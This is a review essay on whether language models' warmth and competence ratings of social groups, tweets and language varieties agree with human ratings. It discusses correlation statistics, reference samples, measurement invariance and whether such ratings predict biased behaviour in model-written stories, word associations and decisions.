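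The results for single groups vary much more. Each tau compares the model's ranking of the sixteen trait pairs within one group with the human ranking. RoBERTa's tau was 0.70 for elderly people, 0.39 for Black people, 0.08 for women and -0.08 for Mormons. By a rough calculation, a tau based on sixteen items must exceed about 0.36 to differ significantly from zero, and only four of the 25 groups reach that. The tau of 0.70 shows that RoBERTa links elderly people to roughly the same traits as human raters do, but it doesn't show where RoBERTa ranks them among other groups.

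Jeoung and colleagues collected no new human ratings, and compared the models with the 2002 survey by looking at which groups clustered together. Their Spearman correlations are between different ratings by the same model. For instance, groups that a model rated as warmer also got higher ratings for how much society helps and protects them, with a rho of 0.63 to 0.66 in the three models. The corresponding correlation in an earlier study of people was 0.73. A model could show a similar correlation even if the groups it rated as warm were not the ones people rate as warm.

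Three people assessed whether each model's ratings fitted its stated reasons, not whether they matched other people's ratings.

The published clusters allow a rough check of how well GPT-3.5's ratings agree with people's. Among the 24 groups compared, 52 pairs share a cluster in the human data. Twenty of those pairs also share a cluster in GPT-3.5's ratings, compared with about 11 expected by chance given the cluster sizes. The match is better than chance but loose, so the study does not establish a strong correlation.

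*How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) ranked only ten groups, all of them occupations. The human ratings came from an earlier survey of 400 online workers, in which about 57 people rated each occupation from 1 to 5. Fraser and colleagues chose a rank correlation because they cared more about the relative differences between groups than about absolute values.

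The researchers asked ChatGPT for adjectives, stereotypes and common beliefs about each occupation, rather than for ratings. This gave about 81 sentences per occupation, in which they replaced the group's name with "these people". A second program scored each sentence by how close it was in meaning to sentences such as "These people are always friendly" or "These people are always unfriendly". The researchers used the average score for each occupation in place of a mean rating from the model.

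For sociability, rho was 0.56. With ten groups, the approximate 95% interval runs from -0.16 to 0.89, so this result alone can't rule out that ChatGPT's ranking of the groups is unrelated to people's. The results were stronger for morality and status, where rho was above 0.5 for ChatGPT, for tweets and for stereotypes that crowd workers had written.

The scoring program also introduces errors. Fraser and colleagues applied it to adjectives from the same people who had given the ratings, and for assertiveness the rho between the program's scores and those ratings was only 0.53. These people had rated farmers as the least assertive occupation but had also called them hard-working and strong, which the program counted as assertive. A low correlation for ChatGPT on this dimension therefore does not necessarily mean that its stereotypes differ from people's.

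### Spelling and the crude baseline

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) has the most informative design of these studies, even though its items are tweets rather than groups. Nguyen and Rosseel wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differ in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". In the United Kingdom, 217 people rated from 0 to 100 how formal the tweets were and how careful their writers seemed, and guessed the writers' ages. Each tweet got about 22 ratings per question. Twelve models answered the same questions about as many times. Some prompts contained one tweet, and others contained both tweets of a pair, as people had seen them.

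The researchers calculated rho both across all 140 tweets and across the 70 differences within pairs, which show how much the unusual spelling changed the rating. Each figure below is the average of the correlations for formality, carefulness and age.

| Model | One tweet per prompt: ratings | One tweet per prompt: differences | Both tweets: ratings | Both tweets: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
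| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | -0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

To test how much the high coefficients mean, Nguyen and Rosseel invented a crude rater that gives every unusually spelled tweet a 0 or a 1 at random, and every conventional tweet a 99 or a 100. Its rho with people is 0.72 across all the tweets and -0.06 across the differences. The rater reaches 0.72 just by telling the two kinds of tweet apart, so a high rho across all the tweets doesn't show that a rater's scores reflect people's perceptions of spelling.

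In another test, invented words replaced the unusual spellings ("biing" for "doin", for example). GPT-5's rho across all the tweets fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, but its rho across the differences fell from 0.52 to about zero. So the correlation across differences depends on the actual spellings, and GPT-5's 0.52 is much better evidence than its 0.85 that the model judges those spellings somewhat as people do.

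It is harder to say whether 0.52 is high. One person's differences correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the question, but GPT-5's figure comes from an average of many answers, and averaging raises the correlation.

The size of the effects also differed. When a tweet contained two swapped letters, people's carefulness ratings fell by 50 points on average and GPT-5's by 72. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings sometimes changed less than people's. For example, a swap in "That's exactly how I feel about that" lowered Claude's formality rating by less than 3 points and people's by 33. Using a scale from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 100 hardly changed the correlations in the four models that the researchers tested.

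### Straattaal: six attributes of two language varieties

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* uses attributes as its items. For both Straattaal and Standard Dutch, 83 Dutch speakers set six sliders, each between two opposites: with or without a migration background, young or old, male or female, low or high social class, from the urban west of the country or elsewhere, and negative or positive. Seven models answered the same twelve questions in eight wordings, five times each. All seven models date from 2025, so even this November 2026 paper does not cover the newest systems.

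Gemma-3-27B had the lowest correlation for each variety's own ratings (0.37), and GPT-5.1 had the highest (0.94). Both values are possible for a rank correlation across six items, which is the number of attributes. With six items, rho must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so GPT-5.1's correlation is significant, while Gemma's could easily be due to chance.

Subtracting the Standard Dutch ratings from the Straattaal ratings gives a measure closer to what most people mean by a stereotype, because it shows what sets Straattaal apart. The paper gives only the range of correlations between models and people on these differences, but it also publishes each model's average difference on each attribute. Recalculating rho from those averages reproduces both ends of the range and gives a value for every model.

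| Model | Rho with people across six differences |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.14 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | -0.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | -0.54 |

Gemma-3-27B had the lowest correlation for the separate ratings but has the second-highest here. A researcher choosing a model to stand in for Dutch respondents could pick or reject it depending on which correlation the paper emphasized.

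None of the seven correlations is statistically significant, and the ranking of people's differences is also uncertain. The two largest, for migration background (45.3) and for negative or positive (44.4), are less than a point apart, so a different sample of 83 people might well reverse them. That would lower GPT-5.1's rho from 0.71 to 0.54.

The instructions to the models explain some of the mismatch. The researchers told the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal in a third of the prompts, and as someone who does not in another third. People who use Straattaal rated it about 21 points more favourably, relative to Standard Dutch, than non-users did. The gap between the models' simulated users and non-users was 68 points. As simulated users, the models preferred Straattaal to Standard Dutch, so averaging those answers with the rest left little of the negative view that people expressed.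 Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average difference on this attribute was 6 points, compared with 44 for people.

On other attributes, the differences between the models' ratings were much closer in size to those between people's ratings. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and both GPT models rated Straattaal 44 to 50 points higher than Standard Dutch on migration background, almost the same difference as in people's ratings. These models clearly reproduce the best-known association with Straattaal, regardless of their rank correlations.

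### The size of gender differences

A rank correlation across two groups can only be 1 or -1, so researchers who compare women and men have to look at the size of the gap instead. Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) measured this gap for warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that ChatGPT's output reproduced people's gender stereotypes and showed larger differences between the genders than content by people did.

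In Ostrow's data, by contrast, all three models showed a smaller competence gap between men and women than people did. Both findings can be true, since Ostrow's models are older and a rating prompt that asks about society's view may bring out milder answers than a request for a story or a picture. Lee describes ChatGPT's output as a whole, so the larger differences could come mainly from the stories and images. If the ratings also show larger differences, they would contradict the idea that chatbots generally compress human stereotypes.

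### The results side by side

In the table, "level" means whether the researchers compared the size of the ratings as well as their order.

| Study | Items | People | Models | Agreement | Level | Uncertainty of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 25 groups on 16 trait pairs | 133 in the United States | BERT, RoBERTa | Tau up to 0.20 | No, the scores are on different scales | Significance only |
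| Jeoung and colleagues | 24 groups in five clusters | 2002 survey | Bard, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 | No correlation with people | Cluster means only | Not applicable |
| Fraser and colleagues | 10 occupations | About 57 per occupation | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Rho 0.56 for sociability, above 0.5 for morality and status | No | No |
| Nguyen and Rosseel | 140 tweets, or 70 differences | 217 in the United Kingdom | 12, including GPT-5 | Rho 0.25 to 0.85, or 0.21 to 0.58 for differences | Yes | No interval with the main results |
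| Straattaal study | 6 attributes, or 6 differences | 83 in the Netherlands | 7, including GPT-5.1 | Rho 0.37 to 0.94, or -0.54 to 0.71 for differences | Yes | No |

Only Fraser and colleagues calculated a correlation across social groups on one dimension, and their model scores come from sentences rather than ratings. Ostrow and Lopez still come closest to the usual question, with seven groups and three old models. The newer studies tested better models and reported levels, but they used tweets and language varieties. None of the five studies gives a confidence interval for its main correlations.

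### Where the differences could come from

Models are easiest to compare within one study, because they are all tested on the same items and against the same human ratings. When Nguyen and Rosseel put both tweets in the prompt, every model except Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the twelve, had a rho between 0.76 and 0.85 across all the tweets. Above a fairly low level of ability, the choice of model made little difference to rho, and newer or larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than both the largest Llama 3.1 model and Llama 4 Maverick.

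Showing GPT-5 both tweets in the prompt instead of one raised its rho by 0.19, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of those eleven models. If one study presents items side by side and another presents them one at a time, a difference of this size between their results is not evidence that the models differ.

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between their correlations to the models alone. RoBERTa's tau of 0.20 is far below the coefficients for chatbots, and RoBERTa is a much weaker model. But Cao and colleagues also calculated their scores from the model's internals and ranked traits and groups together, while most later researchers asked the model for a number. The choice of statistic explains only a little of the gap. If the scores were jointly normal, a tau of 0.20 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.31, still far below 0.8.

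Differences between the items probably explain a good deal of the variation in these correlations. Rho was about 0.9 for the deliberately contrasting profiles in the social-attraction study and 0.62 for the associations in *StereoTales*, which people often disagreed about. Within the spelling study, coefficients are also high for the obvious contrast between normal and unusual spelling and lower for subtler differences.

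Social groups can also split into two obvious sets. People in Ostrow's survey rated men and heterosexual people well above the other five groups on competence. A rater that gave those two groups one score and the other five a lower one would have a rho of 0.79 with people's ratings, the same as GPT-3.5. A rater that ranked the two groups above the other five, but in random order within each set, would have an average rho of 0.63. LLaMA 2's rho of 0.70 is only slightly higher than that, while Gemini 1.5's 0.96 is well above both.

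## Which people the model is compared with

The "human ratings" in such a comparison always come from a particular group of people, called the reference sample. A different sample could have changed the coefficients for all three models in Ostrow's data, even if the models stayed the same.

### Three reference samples

| | Fiske and colleagues | Ostrow and Lopez | *StereoTales* |
|---|---|---|---|
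| Date | Published 2002 | Summer 2024 | Published 2026 |
| Raters | Mainly students | 97 online participants, mostly under 36 | 247 online participants, about 90% White |
| Country | United States | Any, if fluent in English | United Kingdom |
| Question | How society sees a group | How society sees a group | Whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype |

Ostrow and Lopez screened participants for English but not for country, so when asked how "society" sees lesbians, one participant may have thought of Britain and another of the United States. They also point out that polarized news coverage that summer may have affected the answers, while a model's training text probably spans many years.

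About two of the participants (2%) were nonbinary. The mean for nonbinary people, the lowest of the seven groups on competence, therefore comes almost entirely from people outside the group. The survey recorded age range and gender but not sexual orientation, so nobody can check how many raters of gay, lesbian or bisexual people belonged to those groups.

Jeoung and colleagues compared models from 2023 with the 2002 survey. If the model and survey ratings of a group differ, the model may have the stereotype wrong, or the stereotype may have changed since 2002.

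*StereoTales* used only British raters because the researchers expected people from different cultures to disagree strongly about the same stereotype, which would make the average ratings less clear. However, British raters may not recognize a stereotype that is harmful elsewhere. The associations came from stories in ten languages, and about half of the harmful ones that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. For example, a link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. The rho of 0.62 in *StereoTales* measures agreement with British opinion about all of these associations, including those from stories in Hindi or Arabic.

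### The raters' country

The stereotype content model holds up well outside the United States. Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues (2009), in *Stereotype content model across cultures*, tested it on 1,028 people in Europe and East Asia. Warmth and competence separated the groups in every sample, and many groups scored high on one and low on the other. But how particular groups scored depended on who was rating them.

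In one of the studies, students in seven European countries rated the 15 countries then in the European Union. The instructions asked how citizens of the European Community in general saw each country, so all seven samples were describing the views of the same public. Among the Belgian students, the countries that seemed most competitive got much lower warmth ratings (r = -0.86 across the country means), but among the German students there was no such relation (r = 0.04). The mean ratings for competition, warmth or both must therefore have differed considerably between the two samples. Some of the difference may be due to chance, as there were only 43 Belgian students. Still, asking raters for society's view does not remove the influence of the society they live in.

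Samples from Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea rated groups in their own societies. In the American data, mainstream groups such as middle-class people were rated high on both warmth and competence. None of the East Asian samples had a cluster of groups rated high on both. The closest cluster in Hong Kong averaged 3.35 on competence and 3.10 on warmth. A model that rated mainstream groups highest on both would therefore agree better with American raters than with East Asian ones.

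### The raters' own position

People agree much less about warmth than about competence. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues found this in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (2020), a collaboration between supporters of the stereotype content model and of the rival ABC model. They wanted to know why warmth had not appeared as a separate dimension in the ABC studies. They had people in the United States, Germany, India and South Africa rate groups in their own country. Each person rated every group twice, so the researchers could separate a rater's stable opinion of a group from inconsistency.

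| Share of all variation in the ratings | Agency (close to competence) | Beliefs | Communion (close to warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups that raters share | 45% | 37% | 12% |
| Differences between groups that are particular to one rater | 32% | 36% | 48% |

The ABC studies had averaged people's judgements before analysing them, and the averaging removed most of what people thought about warmth.

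Much of the personal part depends on how similar the rater feels to the group. In a survey of 291 Americans, a group's predicted warmth on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.18 when its beliefs were the opposite of the rater's, on a range from conservative to progressive, and 5.72 when they were the same. In an experiment, participants named groups they did not belong to, ranging from very traditional to very modern, and then rated them. The corresponding figures were 2.36 and 7.15.

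The make-up of a sample can reverse the order of the groups being rated. Suppose a survey asks about one very conservative group and one very progressive group, and 80% of the raters are very progressive while 20% are very conservative. Based on the survey estimates, the progressive group's mean warmth would be 0.8 × 5.72 + 0.2 × 3.18, or 5.21, and the conservative group's would be 3.69. Swapping the proportions of raters would swap the two means. Real samples are less extreme, but the mostly young participants researchers recruit online may well differ politically from the rest of the population.

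A large sample does not prevent this. Even if raters share only 12% of the variation, the average of 97 raters has a reliability above 0.9 by a rough calculation, but that only means that another 97 people *from the same population* would give similar averages.

These similarity studies asked people for their own impressions. Asking how society views a group probably weakens the effect, though some of it may remain. Ostrow and Lopez found that models and people agreed more on competence than on warmth, as one would expect if the human warmth means depend more than the competence means on who answered.

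### What an average hides

Koch and colleagues give an example of how averaging can hide disagreement between raters. If one rater scores men 0 and women 100, and another does the reverse, both groups average 50. A model that gave both groups 50 would match the human means exactly, although neither rater thinks the groups are alike.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration with real data, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The researchers described 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, a large political survey, to the model by age, race, gender, education, income, party and other characteristics. They had the model answer as each person 30 times. The questions were feeling thermometers, on which respondents rate their own feelings toward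 a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Across the 11 groups compared, the model's averages were in much the same order as the survey's, and each was within one standard deviation of the survey average for that group. One standard deviation is a lenient standard, because individual feelings vary widely and an average over thousands of people is far more precise than any one answer.

The model's answers varied much less than people's, especially about racial and religious groups. The model also made errors about particular kinds of respondent, often of 10 to 20 points. For example, simulated Democrats rated liberals higher, and conservatives lower, than real Democrats did. These errors largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over all parties.

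The table shows the consequences for one measure, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party. In the 2012 survey, this gap was 47.4 points.

| | Survey, 2016 and 2020 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the gap since 2012 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Respondents needed for an 80% chance of detecting the increase | 129 | 16 |

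A researcher who planned a survey using the model's answers would recruit 16 people for a job that needs 129.

The survey column also shows how quickly a reference sample can go out of date. A model that exactly matched the 2012 party gap would be off by nearly 8 points a few years later.

A model's ratings can also change over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. The line relating the two sets of ratings was July = 19 + 0.75 × April, so a rating of 20 in April corresponded to about 34 in July, and a rating of 80 to about 79. A change like this hardly affects the order of the groups, so it may well not show up in a rank correlation.

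They also asked the model to answer as an "average" citizen and found its answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. This result covers only one old model and two populations in one country, but it does show that an average of everything a model has read need not match the average of the public.

Later research suggests that the narrow spread also occurs in models other than ChatGPT 3.5. Models from 2025 and 2026 varied less than people in *CogGym* and in Suchecki and Florès's simulated survey. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares real and simulated answers to a psychological questionnaire with four subscales. Typical scores did not differ significantly between the two sets on any subscale, but variances differed markedly on all four.

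If simulated members of a social group vary too little, the group looks more uniform than it is. Researchers call this flattening, and group means can't reveal it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports flattening in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. It also warns that prompting a model with an identity can treat that identity as determining what a person thinks. A clear example is the simulated users and non-users of Straattaal, who differed far more than real ones did.

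### Whether a question measures the same thing

A model and a person can both answer 4 to "How sincere are members of this group?" for different reasons. Measurement equivalence, which psychologists usually call measurement invariance, means that a question measures the same thing in two populations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without it, a model's test score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

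The usual test assumes that several questions reflect one underlying quantity, called a factor. For stereotype ratings, that could be an impression of how warm a group is. The rating on trait j is then

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j$$

where η is the impression, the loading λ says how strongly the rating follows it, the intercept τ is the rating expected when η is zero, and ε is everything else. Confirmatory factor analysis checks whether this structure can reproduce the way people's answers to different questions vary together. Researchers then fit it to both populations and require more and more of it to match:

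| Level | What must match | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | Treating the factors as broadly similar |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing differences in the factor |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average levels of the factor |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that differences between averages can't be interpreted until a researcher has established scalar invariance, or a version of it for answers in ordered categories. GPT-3.5's warmth ratings were 0.54 points higher than people's, but this could be a difference in intercepts. If the model adds half a point to its rating on any favourable word, its means will be higher even if its impression of every group matches people's.

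A rank correlation is less vulnerable, because the order of the groups is distorted only if the intercept differs between groups. This could happen if a model rates women high on "nurturing" because "women" and "nurturing" often occur together, regardless of what its other answers imply about women's warmth.

Models have done badly on these tests. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. One questionnaire has 60 questions about six traits. The expected six-factor structure fitted the human answers only moderately, though a more flexible analysis recovered most of it. Fitting the same structure to GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation never reached a solution.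 GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. On the other questionnaire, about dark traits such as sadism, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not vary together enough to suggest any common factor.

Similar average scores do not guarantee equivalence. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, real and simulated people had similar typical scores, but even the configural model did not fit acceptably. A language model's consistent answers to related questions do not guarantee equivalence either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes an earlier test of three models in which the usual measure of consistency looked good but the factor structure fitted very poorly.

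*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that human populations often fail these tests too, particularly across cultures, and rejects the tests as a measure of what a model can do. The point about people is fair, and the moderate fit in Peereboom and colleagues' human sample supports it. But it doesn't justify assuming that models and people are equivalent, and it means that comparisons between human populations need care as well.

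A more serious limitation is that a model answers these questionnaires about itself. A model without anything like a personality could still accurately rate how society sees lawyers. To test stereotype ratings directly, a researcher would need a model and people to rate many groups on every trait, then check whether "sincere", "tolerant" and "friendly" rise and fall together across groups in both sets of ratings. Seven groups are far too few for this, but the roughly one hundred in *STEREOMAP* might be enough.

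### When the average is the right target

Disagreement between raters matters less if the aim is to measure a shared stereotype, as it was for Fiske and colleagues. In that case, respondents who are asked how society views a group are all estimating the same thing, and averaging their answers reduces individual errors. A model that matches the average has matched the intended target, even if its answers vary little.

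Ratings depend on whose view the question asks for. Bye (2020), in *Intergroup Relations During the Refugee Crisis*, randomly assigned 1,062 Norwegians to give either their own view of asylum seekers or the view of people in Norway generally. Those describing the general view rated asylum seekers lower on both warmth and competence. A model's answers to a question about society's view should therefore not be compared with people's personal opinions.

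This defence of the average works best for competence, on which people agree more, and for a sample from one society. It is weaker for the 2024 survey, whose participants may have been describing several societies. People can also be wrong about what others think. Bisbee and colleagues cite evidence that Americans overestimate how polarized other people's attitudes are. The defence does not apply to feeling thermometers, or to any study that uses a model in place of individual respondents, because in those cases the researcher also wants to know about the disagreement.

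The difference between personal and societal views might also explain a pattern in GPT-3.5's ratings. Bye describes earlier experiments in which people's own views were more favourable than their account of society's. The gap was mainly on the dimension society rated low, which was competence for groups seen as warm but incompetent and warmth for groups seen as competent but cold. Similarly, GPT-3.5's ratings exceeded those in Ostrow's survey most on competence for women and on warmth for men. A model could produce both results if its answers shifted from society's view towards a polite personal one. Researchers could test this by asking a model and a sample of people for both personal and societal views.

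## What agreement with human ratings says about bias

When a model is asked how society views nonbinary people and rates them 2 for "competent", the rating is a claim about society's view, and it may well be right. Many people in Ostrow's survey gave similar ratings after being told to set their own opinions aside. If the rating alone were enough to call the model biased, those people would have to be called biased too.

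### Knowing, endorsing, using and harming

"The model is biased" can mean at least four different things. The table uses the stereotype that women are less competent than men.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The model can report that society holds the stereotype | Answers to societal-view questions that match people's |
| Endorsing | The model presents the stereotype as true | Answers about what women and men are actually like |
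| Using | The stereotype changes what the model does in another task | Different treatment of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical |
| Harming | Someone is worse off as a result | Effects on the people the output describes or makes decisions about |

When a question asks how society views different groups, a high correlation with human ratings is direct evidence only that the model knows the stereotypes. A sociologist who studies racism could probably predict the results of such a survey very well. Some useful tasks require this knowledge. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against aiming for a model with no associations at all, because such a model might be unable to detect stereotypes.

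Endorsing a stereotype is hard to define for a model, which may not have opinions in the ordinary sense. A workable substitute is the model's answer to a question that doesn't attribute the view to anyone else. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* comes closer to using such a question than Ostrow and Lopez do, because its prompt requests the model's "default impression" of people from a region. But a model might still respond with the impression most people have.

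A model's description of a group can differ sharply from the answers it gives as a member of that group. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed inkblots and abstract art to people and two small models, and collected the words they associated with the pictures. Some participants answered for themselves, while others predicted how members of a group would answer. The models did both tasks, with a prompt such as "You are a Republican" for the direct answers. A classifier then predicted the group from the words alone.

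When GPT-4o mini answered as a Republican or a Democrat, the classifier guessed the party correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. When the model predicted what Republicans and Democrats would say, the classifier was right 90.4% of the time. The corresponding figures for people were 49.3% and 65.0%. The model stereotyped the two parties heavily when predicting their answers, but not when answering as a member of one. The difference was less clear for introverts and extroverts, whom the classifier could often tell apart even when the model answered as one.

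### The argument that stereotypes leak into behaviour

There is still a serious argument for treating the ratings as evidence of bias and an early warning about a model's behaviour. A model probably doesn't store facts about society's opinions separately. It learned that people see women as nurturing from the same kind of text it used to learn to write stories and job references. A survey prompt tells the model to report other people's views, but a request for a story doesn't, so the association may influence the story without anyone noticing.

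If the argument is right, models should treat groups differently in tasks that don't mention stereotypes, and the ratings should predict those differences. There is good evidence that models treat groups differently in such tasks, but much less evidence that the ratings predict how.

Ostrow and Lopez tested this with stories. They gave the same three models five prompts, such as a request for a story about a lesbian character, and collected 50 texts per group. They counted words associated with warmth and competence. The groups' relative positions on competence roughly followed the survey, but overall the stories matched the survey less consistently than the models' ratings had.

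The stories differed most clearly in content, emphasizing warmth for women and competence for men. All three models often used words about struggle in stories about nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and a bisexual character was called "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals".

A story in which villagers condemn a bisexual character may be sympathetic to that character, but Ostrow and Lopez object to the pattern across stories, which makes painful experience the defining feature of these groups' lives. Warmth and competence ratings don't capture this pattern because neither dimension is about hardship. So the stories support the claim that models use stereotypes in other tasks, but they also show that trait ratings can miss the stereotypes that matter in those tasks. There were no human-written stories for comparison.

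### Stories from 23 models

*StereoTales* provides much stronger evidence, from about 650,000 stories by 23 recent models. Each prompt set one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. Three other models then identified the character's remaining attributes. An association between attributes a and b counted if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2:

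$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

For example, if 4% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers classed an association as harmful if the median human rating of its harmfulness was at least 4 out of 5.

Every model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 linked nonbinary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better. But Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias.

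The models' ratings of harm broadly agreed with people's (covered in the section on levels), so models write associations that models also rate as harmful. These ratings are averages over all 23 models, and don't show how often a particular model rated an association from its own stories as harmful. The models underrated the harm of associations involving education, employment and income, which were among the most common harmful ones in the stories. Asking a model to check its own stories would therefore work least well on these common associations.

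This evidence supports the leak argument, because models that do well on explicit tests still use stereotypes when they write. But if a model can label an association harmful and then use it in its own text, its answers to rating questions are a weak guide to its behaviour, whether those answers look good or bad.

Some of the associations may also reflect real differences, such as who tends to hold which jobs. Lift compares a model's stories with one another, not with real-world data, so it can't show which ones do. An accurate association can still reinforce a harmful stereotype, but it is weaker evidence that the model has distorted anything.

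### Word associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing tests. When questions gave too little information to decide between two people, 98% of its answers stated this.

The researchers then used a less direct method. They gave the model a list of words and had it write one of two group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to girls, five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to boys, five of them sciences. The bias score adds the two shares that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1:

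$$\text{bias} = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete association. In another example, GPT-4 labelled all eight positive words "white" and all eight negative words "black", which gives a score of 1.

In a matching decision test, each model wrote profiles of two people and assigned them to two roles. After describing a young couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. On average, the eight models' decisions disadvantaged marginalized groups, though for sexual orientation they favoured gay candidates. The decisions differed significantly from chance for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

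Bai and colleagues linked the tests by having GPT-4 do both in a single prompt. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 3.4. If the probability of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

This is the most direct evidence for the leak argument, but it has limits. GPT-4 wrote its word associations before making the decision, so the associations may have influenced it. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and a less similar task might show a weaker link. Finally, a forced word association is not a trait rating, so the result doesn't show that warmth and competence ratings predict decisions.

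GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. For example, it usually agreed that female students should study science. Most trait ratings also concern one group at a time, so they may miss preferences that appear only when a model has to choose.

### From trait ratings to choices

The regional study has both trait ratings and choices from the same six current models. In each choice task, the model read about two people who were identical except for their home region in China and had to pick one, such as the student who would do better at university or the person it would trust with an important matter. The tasks covered all pairs of the 34 regions in both orders. A region's decision score is the share of its comparisons it won.

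Claude-Sonnet-5 gave the regions the most similar trait ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.43, but it was one of the two models whose choices depended most on region. GLM-5.2 had the most varied ratings (0.66) and the least varied decision scores. Someone comparing these two models by the spread of their ratings would wrongly expect Claude-Sonnet-5 to treat people more equally.

However, a model that follows one fixed order of preference in every comparison has decision scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, the highest possible with 34 regions, even if its preferences are very slight. Claude-Sonnet-5 reached 0.30 on all three education tasks. This shows that its preferences between otherwise identical students were very consistent, but not that they were strong. A small difference in the students' grades might have outweighed them.

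Two models can rank groups almost identically on competence and still favour different students, and GLM-5.2 is the clearest example. Its ranking of the regions on competence correlated with each of the other five models' rankings at 0.89 to 0.94. Its education choices correlated with theirs at only -0.02 to 0.40, while the other five models' choices correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.97.

The ratings are not irrelevant, though. The study reports no correlation between ratings and choices, but it does report how each correlates with regional GDP, and this sets a minimum. If two rankings correlate with a third at a and b, their correlation with each other is at least

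$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For Claude-Sonnet-5, the correlations with GDP are 0.82 for competence ratings and 0.73 for education choices, so the ratings and choices must correlate with each other at 0.21 or more, and possibly much more. For GLM-5.2, the correlations with GDP are 0.84 and 0.17, so the minimum is -0.39, and the correlation between ratings and choices could be positive or negative.

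Warmth ratings seem to predict the models' choices less well. Regions with higher incomes tended to get slightly lower warmth ratings (an average correlation of -0.31), but the models chose people from those regions more often as romantic partners, colleagues and people to trust (0.72). The warmth the models reported probably did not drive those choices.

### Evidence from hiring

Stereotypes can also be present inside a model without visibly changing its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small open models. They compared each model's internal activity on sentences an expert might write ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") with its activity on sentences a beginner might write. The average difference gave them a direction that represents expertise, and they could then push the model's activity along it while the model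 judged 111 CVs for an IT job.

Gemma 2 2B normally said yes to 49.6% of the candidates, but to 74.6% when the researchers pushed its internal activity towards expertise and 24.8% when they pushed it the other way. The models' internal expertise scores also differed between demographic groups, so stereotypes could have influenced decisions through these scores. Yet the hiring rates did not differ significantly by group. With one job and 111 CVs, the study could have missed a small effect.

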